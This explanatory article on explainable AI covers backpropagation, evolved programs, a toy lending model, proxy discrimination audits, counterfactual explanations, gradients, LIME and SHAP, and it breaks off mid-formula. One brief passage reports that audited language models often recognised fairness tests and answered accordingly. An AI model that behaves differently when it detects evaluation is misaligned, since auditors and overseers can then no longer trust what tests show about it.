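# Explaining the decisions of neural networks and evolved programs

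## Why a trained model does not come with reasons

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to explain why a computer model produced a particular output. The need for it comes from machine learning, in which programmers supply examples and a way of scoring answers instead of writing rules, and an automatic procedure searches for a model that scores well. The result is often an opaque model, one whose outputs people can observe but cannot readily explain in terms a person understands. Neural networks and programs produced by simulated evolution both have a reputation for being opaque. Researchers mostly respond with post-hoc explanations. A separate procedure or the model itself produces these accounts of a decision after training, and they can be false even when they sound sensible.

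In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014) illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary lawsuit. A bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When ten people apply who seem equally qualified to a separate panel of human judges, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

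The ten applications are decent evidence that race, or something correlated with it, affects the bank's decisions, but they don't show what that something is. If the bank uses a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, it may prove "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it is judging people by race. If the bank uses a decision tree, an auditor might inspect it and find that it considers where applicants were born or used to live, and marks down those from poor areas. The address would then be a proxy, an input that carries information about something the model never received. They wrote this before most current explanation methods existed, but the contrast depends on how people make these models, which has changed much less.

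### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple curve or threshold. The units usually sit in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, such as the facts on a bank's application form, and the last gives the output, such as a credit score. The units in between are called hidden units.

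Training means finding good weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that made this practical for networks with hidden units, and Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, still count its family of methods as the most widely used. It starts from small random weights. The network receives an example and computes its output layer by layer. A program then compares that output with the desired one, and adds up the error over all the examples:

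E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the actual output and d the desired output. Next the program works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much E would change if that weight alone rose a little. This quantity is the derivative ∂E/∂w. Finally each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step. Then the whole cycle runs again, often many thousands of times.

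The formula for the error E contains only the actual and desired outputs, and the task does not specify what state any hidden unit should be in. Whatever the hidden units come to respond to, they do so because it helped reduce the output error.

Rumelhart and colleagues gave two examples small enough to inspect. In the first, a network with six inputs, each on or off, had to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns, it did this with two hidden units, using weights that nobody had designed. The weights on mirror-image positions had become equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. Their sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which ensures that no asymmetrical pattern cancels.

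The second example bears on the bank's defence. The researchers drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network received a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt) and had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network had come to encode nationality because the distinction was useful for naming relatives. A lending network that is not given applicants' race could likewise come to encode it from whatever on the form correlates with race.

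With only six hidden units in a layer, the researchers could draw every weight as a black or white rectangle and inspect them all by eye. A current language model has billions of weights, too many to inspect this way.

### Evolving a program

A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps, varies and recombines the best-scoring candidates over many generations. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, first described the method in the 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes its simplest form. The search begins with a population of random candidates, each written as a string of 0s and 1s, and a fitness function scores each one. The program then picks pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores. Each pair produces two offspring by crossover, which swaps the ends of the parents' strings. Cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third digit gives 10011111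 and 11100100. Mutation flips an occasional digit at random. The offspring replace the old population, and the cycle repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more. Because every step involves chance, two runs on the same problem will generally differ in detail.

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that can be described in a paragraph. The result of the search is what judges mortgage applications, so the result is what needs explaining. It may be a list of settings, a formula or a complete program. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's phrase "a genetic algorithm produced by directed evolution" conflates the search with its result. When the candidates are programs or formulas, the method is called genetic programming.

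A short evolved program can be easy to read and still contain an instruction that misleads the reader. In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell describes an experiment by John Koza, who developed genetic programming, to evolve a program that stacks lettered blocks to spell "universal" from any starting arrangement. Koza began with 300 random programs and scored each on 166 arrangements. The best program in generation 5 solved ten of them, and one in generation 10 solved them all. It moves every block onto the table, then keeps adding the next block needed until the word is complete. Its outermost instruction is EQ, which tests whether two values are equal, but nothing uses the result. EQ survived because the computer runs its two parts in order before comparing them, so in practice it means "do this, then do that".

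Mitchell's own experiments, with James Crutchfield and others, produced programs that are even harder to read. They evolved rules for updating a row of 149 cells, each of which is 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of the three neighbours on either side. The goal was for the whole row to become 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and 0s otherwise. Each rule is a table of 128 binary entries, and a person can't tell from reading them what the row will do as a whole.

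The researchers ran the search 300 times, and on most runs it found a crude shortcut. One such rule turned the row to 0s unless it contained a block of about seven or more neighbouring 1s, which the rule then spread. Roughly half the runs produced shortcuts of this kind, and roughly half produced the opposite, spreading blocks of 0s. The rule that spread 1s classified about 90 percent of the test rows correctly in the generation where it first appeared, since a row with many 1s is likely to have a long block of them somewhere. Its accuracy was 65 percent on a harder sample, in which 0s and 1s were nearly balanced, and 50 percent on rows of 999 cells, no better than guessing. The researchers could therefore learn very little from a high fitness score about how the rule was getting its answers.

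Mitchell regards this as a general problem. The researcher selects for high fitness without specifying how to achieve it, and must then work out how the resulting program functions, as biologists must with the products of natural selection. Evolved programs also tend to contain a lot of irrelevant code, and isolating the relevant code by hand is laborious and sometimes almost impossible.

### What a decision tree does differently

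A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the inputs. Each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Here too, a learning program usually builds the tree from examples, so the programmer writes none of the questions. The program looks for the question that best separates, say, the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats the search within each group.

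The procedure is therefore about as automatic as the other two, but it produces a tree in which every question is about a named input. Any applicant's route through the tree can be put into words: adequate income, short credit history, address in a poor area, refuse. An auditor who finds the address question knows that the model uses address, but still needs other information, such as who lives where, to establish that address stands in for race.

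The extent of the advantage is less certain than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's contrast suggests. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who says a decision tree "would be transparent, even if it might be complex". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more doubtful about large systems, and asks in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* whether a system of written rules that is easy to inspect at 200 rules is still easy to inspect at 100,000. They can both be right, because a person can easily trace one applicant's path through an enormous tree without knowing how the tree treats applicants in general.

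### Where the opacity comes from

The people who trained these networks or ran these searches understood the method they were using. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that how to train a network is well understood, and that students in a first machine learning class often write the procedure themselves. The trained network is hard to understand, even though its owner can print out everything it did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the complete record of the calculation gives what they call a straightforward explanation of any output of any network. That record amounts to a proof that this input gives this output, but for a large network it is billions of multiplications long. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), grants that such a record is causal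 and falsifiable, but objects that it treats every input separately, so someone who has read the record for one applicant knows nothing about the next.

The record is so unhelpful because of how the model was trained. The error and fitness scores reward outputs, so two networks that refuse the same bad risks receive the same score, even if one refuses them for a good reason and the other for a bad one. No one wrote the intermediate steps, either. In ordinary software, a programmer chose and named each variable for a purpose, and a reader can check the code against that purpose. A hidden unit has weights but no stated purpose. It may also serve several purposes at once, in which case no single name describes it.

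It is also hard to understand how the weights came to have their values. Stein and Raidl separate "prediction opacity", ignorance of what patterns a finished model has picked up, from "learning opacity", ignorance of how training behaves. They argue that someone with the code, the data and all the settings has a complete description of the learning process but may still not understand it. One reason is that each change to a weight depends on the current values of potentially all the other weights, and its new value then affects how they change, so the history of one weight cannot be explained separately. Another reason is that the result can depend on how the initial weights are chosen. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task with one method of drawing the initial random weights and failed with another, although the two methods differed in a single parameter. Researchers often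 have to choose such settings by trial and error because they cannot foresee the effect.

Stein and Raidl are concerned with the combined effect of a very large number of training steps. A student can still write the training program in an afternoon, because that only requires knowing the rule for each step.

Secrecy is a separate problem, though people often confuse it with this one. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes two ways of classifying opacity. Jenna Burrell, in 2016, listed three sources: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Cynthia Rudin, in 2019, distinguished models that are too complex for anyone to follow from models that are closed only to people without access. The two problems need different remedies. A court can end the secrecy by ordering a bank to hand over its model, but if the model is a large neural network, the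 court gets the weights and a rejected applicant still has no reason for the decision. If the bank instead kept a three-question decision tree secret, the applicant would know just as little, but the bank would know exactly why it had refused her.

### The lending model

An invented example makes it possible to check explanations against the truth, which is seldom possible with a real network. The lending model has three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

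- I is 1 if the applicant has an adequate income.
- T is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history.
- A is 1 if the applicant's address is in a poor area.

It has one hidden unit, h, and computes a score:

h = max(0, T + A − 1)

Score = 40 + 30I − 10T − 30h

The bank approves at 50 or more. The function "max" takes the larger of two numbers, so h is 1 when T and A are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart and colleagues discuss the same kind of hidden feature, which responds when two inputs are on together, as a way to solve a problem that direct connections from input to output cannot solve. With three yes-or-no inputs, there are only eight possible applicants.

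| I | T | A | h | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refuse |

The last row, (1,1,1), describes an applicant with an adequate income, a short credit history and an address in a poor area. For her, h is 1 and the score is 40 + 30 − 10 − 30 = 30, so the model refuses her the loan. Everyone else with an adequate income gets it. A poor address by itself doesn't change the score, as the two scores of 70 show, and a short history by itself lowers it by 10 points, but the two together lower it by 40.

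The formula does not include race. But if black applicants in the bank's city more often have both a short credit history and an address in a poor area, the model will still refuse them more often. Genetic programming could also produce this formula, so it can serve as an example of an evolved program as well as a very small network.

### Five claims an explanation can make

Suppose the refused applicant asks someone at the bank why. That person might make any of the following claims, each of which would sound like the reason in conversation.

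1. The output depends on this input. ("With an address elsewhere, you would have had the loan.")
2. This input contributed so much. ("Your address cost you 15 points.")
3. These internal steps produced the output. ("A hidden unit that detects a short history together with a poor area took off 30 points.")
4. Training produced those steps for this reason. ("Past borrowers with both features defaulted more often.")
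5. The decision was justified. ("We were right to refuse you.")

Anyone who can run the lending model can check the claim about dependence by changing A from 1 to 0, which raises her score from 30 to 60. The figure of 15 points, however, depends on a convention, though a reasonable one, of dividing the hidden unit's 30 points equally between the short history and the poor address. The unit subtracts those points only when the two occur together, and the formula does not determine how much to attribute to each.

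A claim about internal steps needs yet another kind of evidence, because many different models fit the same data. The formula 30 + 30I − 10T − 10A, with the same pass mark of 50, has no hidden unit but makes the same decision as the original model for each of the eight applicants. In this formula, a poor address lowers everyone's score by 10 points. Someone who saw only the decisions could not tell which formula the bank was using, and the explanation that a unit detects a combination would be true of only one of them. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible.

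Much of the disagreement over whether neural networks can be explained comes from confusing different kinds of explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) notes that some researchers accept an explanation that names the relevant attributes, and that neural networks are explainable by this narrow standard. Others want an account of how the network itself operates. The paper adds that even methods that use information from inside the network cannot guarantee that their explanation comes from the same operation that made the decision.

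The lending model is fully transparent, but reading it doesn't explain why its weights have the values they do. The weight of −30 may reflect real defaults, or it may reflect which people the bank chose to lend to in earlier years or how its staff recorded late payments. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that to learn why a model's rules are what they are, one has to investigate how people developed the model. That means asking about the data, the choice of target and the developers' decisions, and it applies to a decision tree as much as to a network.

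Justification is harder still. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can sensibly describe, from nonintuitive models, whose rules are clear but nobody can see why they should hold. People usually judge a rule by intuition, accepting it if it makes sense to them. Selbst and Barocas think intuition is a poor guide to machine learning, which people value partly because it finds statistical relationships that defy intuition. This is awkward for the field because, according to Zerilli in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most XAI research treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether a decision is justified.

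Which claim matters depends on who is asking. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) gives some typical questions. The people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. A person affected by its decisions is more likely to ask whether she is being treated fairly or what she could do differently next time. "Move house" correctly tells the refused applicant what she could do differently, but it does not tell her whether it is fair for the bank to count her address against her at all.

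## Testing the model from outside

Anyone who can submit applications to a model and see its decisions can test it by changing an input and checking whether the decision changes. This tests the claim that the decision depends on that input, even if the bank keeps its model secret.

### Matched applications

The ten applicants in the mortgage case are a simple version of such a test. Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't say how many of them were black. Suppose five were black and five white, and the bank refused five. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, so a bank that chose at random would have a 1 in 252 chance, or about 0.4 percent, of refusing all five black applicants and no white ones. The figure assumes that someone chose the ten before knowing the results. A lawyer who submitted twenty such batches and reported only the most striking would have about a 1 in 13 chance of finding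 this result by luck.

Ten real people also differ in many ways that the panel of judges may have ignored. An auditor gets a sharper result by submitting one application twice with a single field altered. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, any difference between the two decisions must come from that field. Here is the result of altering only the address in the lending model:

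| I | T | Score if A = 0 | Score if A = 1 | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 30 | yes |

Among applicants with an adequate income, the address matters only for those with a short credit history. An auditor who tested only those with long histories, perhaps thinking that strong applications make the fairest test, would find no effect. An auditor who sees only decisions would also miss the effect in the second row, where the poor address lowers the applicant's score by 30 points but the model would refuse him anyway.

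Larger models have far too many combinations for a table like this, so auditors run thousands of pairs and count the discordant ones, in which the two versions receive different decisions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the discordant pairs lean one way more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeded, and c the number in which only the second did. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 language models acting as résumé screeners. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively black or distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the black name in 443. That makes χ²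 about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level, although the overall gap in success rates was only 2.12 percentage points. Every model in the study released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one in favour of black names, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to its successors.

### Approval rates by group

The other evidence in the mortgage lawsuit was statistical, and the lending model shows how a gap between groups can arise without race as an input. Suppose that everyone who applies has an adequate income, and that half of each racial group has a short credit history, regardless of address. Suppose also that 60 percent of black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants live in poor areas. The model refuses only people with both a short history and a poor address:

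Black applicants refused: 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent

White applicants refused: 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent

It therefore approves 70 percent of black applicants and 90 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.78. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that lending practitioners calculate this figure, the adverse impact ratio, to look for disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that falls more heavily on one group. The lending model would fall just short of 0.8, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb in employment cases.

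The ratio depends on the applicants as well as the model. If only 40 percent of black applicants lived in poor areas, the same formula would approve 80 percent of them, and the ratio would rise to a comfortable 0.89. The "steadily dropping" approval rate in the lawsuit could therefore come from a change in the bank's applicants, without any change in the model.

In this example the two groups have the same incomes and credit histories, so the gap must come from the address. Real groups differ in many ways, so auditors need to compare similar people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that even when a model has a field for race, changing that field alone is a weak test, because the inputs that correlate with race stay the same. The paper instead matches each person with the most financially similar person from the other group who had the same recorded outcome. A simplified version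 works on the lending model, which has no race field. An auditor pairs each black applicant with a white applicant who has the same income and credit history, without changing their addresses. In 100 such pairs, one would expect the model to refuse only the black applicant in 24 and only the white applicant in 4.

### Searching for a proxy

To find out which input carries the information about race, an auditor can try to predict race from the inputs that the bank permits. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) measures success by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy would mislead, because if 90 percent of applicants are white and the rest are black, always guessing "white" is right 90 percent of the time without using the inputs at all. That strategy's balanced error rate is 50 percent, since it is wrong about none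 of the white applicants and all of the black ones.

With the population above, guessing that people from poor areas are black and everyone else is white is wrong for 40 percent of black applicants and 20 percent of white ones. The balanced error rate is 30 percent, so address carries a fair amount of information about race. Guessing from credit history gives a balanced error rate of 50 percent, no better than chance. The bank's decisions also carry some information about race, since guessing that refused applicants are black and approved ones are white gives a rate of 40 percent.

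To count as a proxy, address must also influence the model's score, because a bank could collect addresses and ignore them. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of the model that is associated with the protected trait and influences the output. Credit history influences the lending model's score but has no association with race in this population. Address has both properties, although an auditor would need the right matched pairs to discover its influence. To identify which part of the formula is the proxy, the auditor would need access to the formula, which *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) assumes.

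A combination of inputs can be a proxy for race even when no single input is. Suppose half of black applicants and half of white applicants answer yes to each of two yes-or-no questions. If black applicants always give the same answer to both questions and white applicants always give different answers, neither question predicts race by itself, but the two together reveal it perfectly. Checking one input at a time would miss this. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) therefore argues that the checking model must be able to detect any kind of relationship the deployed model might contain.

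Such a thorough search produces false alarms. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, nine or ten would look like proxies by chance even if none were. An auditor can recheck the flagged pairs on applicants whose data wasn't used in the search.

### An audit of language models as mortgage underwriters

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a matched-pair test on four language models, using details of real mortgage applications from the records that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The applications were from five states and dated from 2023, and the original lender had refused each one. Each was for a home in a census tract (a neighbourhood-sized area) where most residents were black or Hispanic, or at least 30 percent were Asian. For each application, the researchers found a tract in the same metropolitan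 area that had a similar income level and was at least 70 percent white. They then gave the model the application twice, without the applicant's race, changing only the tract's relative income and its percentage of minority residents.

This produced 8,373 pairs. The models were small and open, with 7 to 8 billion weights. The table gives each model's refusal gap under the plain instructions, averaged over 15 combinations of state and minority group.

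| Model | Average gap in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applications with the original tract and 34.0 percent of the same applications with the white tract. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut the average gap for Llama-3.1-8B to 5.6 points but slightly raised it for Qwen2.5-7B.

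Mistral-7B would pass most audits of decisions. But Agarwal and colleagues also asked the model to choose reasons from the nine standard codes that lenders use, and compared the pairs in which it had refused both versions. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral-7B gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the original tract and 2.56 with the white one. It cited "other", which gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute, in 51.3 percent of refusals with the original tract and 7.7 percent with the white one.

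The result is good evidence that these models' outputs depend on the neighbourhood fields, but weaker evidence about lending in practice. The prompts contained no credit scores, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the models rely more on the other information. Tract income varied slightly with the minority percentage, so the two effects are not completely separate. The models were also given the minority percentage as a number, whereas a model that sees only an address would have to infer it.

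In another audit from the same year, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer and mostly much larger models, varying only the applicant's name. They found almost no effect, and none of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction for multiple testing. The two studies changed different inputs in different models, so they don't contradict each other. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names, it ranked them equal every time, and when they asked what the request was for, models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. In rankings of applications that did differ, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured. They conclude that an audit is evidence only about the interface and wording it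 used.

### Counterfactual explanations

A refused loan applicant can use the same procedure in reverse to ask what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. The answer, called a counterfactual explanation, gives a changed input, usually the one closest to the original, for which the model would have decided differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such answers instead of an account of how the model works. In the paper's example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

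Finding it is a search much like training. In training, the examples stay fixed and a program adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the applicant, looking for the altered input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. The program raises λ, the weight on the first term, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It then repeats the search from several random starting points, because a search can get stuck and different starts may give different answers.

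The choice of distance matters a great deal, since there is no obvious exchange rate between a pound of income and a year of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by the median absolute deviation of that input, which is a measure of how much it typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance also tends to favour solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to communicate.

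Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one black student, the counterfactual that gave an average prediction was a higher exam score together with being white, which proves that her prediction depended on race. For a white student with a low score, the same network gave a counterfactual that changed only the exam score. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected trait unchanged is no evidence that the trait was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistics are a better way to find systematic bias.

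The lending model refused applicant (1,1,1), who has two counterfactuals that need only one change. With an address elsewhere she would score 60, and with a longer credit history she would score 70. Both are true, and they are equally near if distance is the number of changes. The bank can leave out her address and tell her only that a longer credit history would have got her the loan.

A model with more inputs gives more explanations to choose from. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared the explanations that several published algorithms gave for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Two algorithms each changed a single input, but not the same one, while another changed all fourteen, including the applicant's sex. A lender could truthfully give whichever explanation suited it.

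It is also hard to catch a lender doing this. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one existed under the lender's own rule for choosing. In one experiment, a simulated provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code could check ten cases and find nothing wrong. A check of a hundred cases found eight explanations that were worse than the stated rule allowed. Even the larger check wouldn't catch the bank in the lending example, because its two counterfactuals tie and it has broken no rule. A lender can also look at the candidates before announcing a rule that ranks its favourite highest.

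One remedy is to give applicants more counterfactuals, but this eventually risks revealing the model, which firms usually want to keep secret (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*). For the lending model, eight answers would be enough to reconstruct every decision. But Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that a single counterfactual gives no useful information about how an arbitrarily complex model treats other people.

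### Acting on the answer

An applicant who receives a counterfactual may not be able to act on it. She can lengthen her credit history only by waiting, and she may not be able to afford to move. Changing one input can also change another. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that considers income and length of employment. If an applicant takes a better-paid job to reach the income given in the explanation, his length of employment drops to zero and the model may reject him again. If he stays in his job and waits for a raise, both inputs improve, and he may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

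Even a change that reverses the model's decision may not change the person's actual risk. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a model that predicts whether hospital visitors have Covid, based partly on their symptoms. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and be let in while still infected. They distinguish acceptance, in which the model's prediction changes, from improvement, in which what it predicts changes. Moving to a richer area would get the refused applicant her loan, but she would be no more likely to repay it than before unless something about the old area was causing people to default.

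If many applicants made such a move, address would predict default less well, and the bank would have reason to retrain its model. An applicant might then pay for the move and find that it no longer helps under the new model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring this and treating the deployed model as fixed.

König and colleagues conclude that giving advice and providing grounds for a challenge are different goals. Advice should be selective and reflect what causes people to repay, while an explanation meant for a challenge should reflect what the model did. Of the refused applicant's two counterfactuals, the one about building a longer credit history is probably more useful as advice, but she needs to know about the address if she wants to contest the decision.

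### Same answers, different workings

Submitting all eight possible applications to the lending model would show every way its decisions depend on its inputs. Most real models have too many possible applications to try them all, since thirty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a billion. A test can establish dependence for the kinds of applicant and the changes that the auditor tried. If it finds none, the decisions may still depend on those inputs in cases the auditor didn't try.

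The formula without a hidden unit matched the lending model's decisions but not its scores. Even a complete table of scores would leave the internal route open, though, because this alternative matches those too:

g = max(0, T − A)

Score = 40 + 30I − 40T + 30g

The alternative network penalises every short credit history heavily, and its hidden unit then adds points back for applicants who live outside a poor area. The original's hidden unit instead subtracts points when a short history is combined with a poor address. An applicant could not learn from any outside test which of the two networks had refused her.

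Hidden differences of this kind can matter in practice. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a language model that approved matched mortgage applications at almost the same rate whichever race the applicant's name suggested. They found race-related signals inside the model and could reverse its decisions by artificially strengthening those signals.

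## Scoring how much each input contributed

The refused applicant can find out that a different address or a longer credit history would have got her the loan, but she may also want to know how much her address and her credit history each counted against her. An attribution is a set of numbers that divides the model's output among its inputs. Usually it divides the difference between her score of 30 and the score of a reference input, or the average score of a set of reference inputs. The reference input or set is called the baseline.

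### The gradient

The backward calculation used in training can also find how steeply the score F would rise or fall if input i increased slightly. This slope, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the gradient for input i.

For applicant (1,1,1), the hidden unit h is switched on and rises one for one with either T or A. The score's gradient with respect to T is therefore −40, of which −10 is direct and −30 comes through h. A affects the score only through h, so its gradient is −30.

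These numbers are slopes, and their sum does not equal the points she lost. They add up to −70, but an applicant with neither problem scores 70, only 40 points more than she does. The gradient counts the hidden unit's 30-point penalty twice because a small reduction in either input would start to shrink it.

A gradient can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a model adds points for income up to £50,000 and none beyond that. For someone earning £80,000, the gradient for income is zero, even though her income added the maximum number of points to her score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a basic failure and presents a method designed to avoid it.

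### Integrated gradients

Their method, integrated gradients, measures the slope all the way from the baseline to the real input instead of only at the end. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, draws a straight line from it to the input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies by how far each input moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Take as the baseline (1,0,0), an applicant with the same income, a long credit history and an address outside a poor area. Along the line, T and A rise together from 0 to 1. In the first half their sum is below 1, the hidden unit is off, and the slopes are −10 for T and 0 for A. In the second half the unit is on and the slopes are −40 and −30. The averages are:

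T: ½(−10) + ½(−40) = −25

A: ½(0) + ½(−30) = −15

The contributions add up to −40, exactly the difference between her score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. On a real network, a program estimates the contributions by adding up the slopes at evenly spaced points. The researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the true difference.

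The line passes through applicants who cannot exist, such as one who is half in a poor area, and the attribution depends on how the network would score them. The alternative network at the end of the previous section gives every possible applicant the same score as the original, but its hidden unit computes max(0, T − A). On this line T − A is always zero, where the function bends and has no single slope. Machine learning software usually takes the slope there as zero, which gives attributions of −40 for T and 0 for A.

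### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no slopes. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, fits a simple formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

First the analyst describes the case as a list of parts that can each be present or absent, such as the words in a document. A program makes copies with random parts removed and records the model's output f(z) for each copy z. It then looks for the simple formula g that makes this total smallest:

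Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is the list of parts present in the copy. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so the formula has to fit best near the case in question. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which might, for example, rule out formulas that use more than ten words.

For the refused applicant, suppose "absent" means setting an input to 0, and leave her income alone. There are then only four copies, counting the unaltered one. Give that one a weight of 1, each copy with one change ½, and the copy with two changes ¼. The best-fitting formula is:

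Score ≈ 83.3 − 30T − 20A

The formula gives her 33.3 instead of her real score of 30, and it gives the applicant with neither problem 83.3 instead of 70. No choice of weights would make the formula exact, because a simple sum has no term for the combination of T and A. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the user the result.

The attribution also depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all four copies count equally, LIME gives −25 and −15, the same as integrated gradients. As the weights fall more steeply, its numbers approach −40 and −30, the same as the gradient. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) criticised LIME for setting these weights by rule of thumb.

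### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. Each member's share is the average change in the total when that member joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time. In SHAP the members are the inputs, and an input "joins" when it changes from its baseline value to its real one.

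From the baseline (1,0,0) to the refused applicant there are two inputs to change, and so two orders:

| Order | Change when T is added | Change when A is added |
|---|---|---|
| T, then A | 70 to 60: −10 | 60 to 30: −30 |
| A, then T | 70 to 30: −40 | 70 to 70: 0 |
| Average | −25 | −15 |

Income gets 0 because it is the same in both. The "15 points" for her address in the first section is this figure. For n inputs the general formula is:

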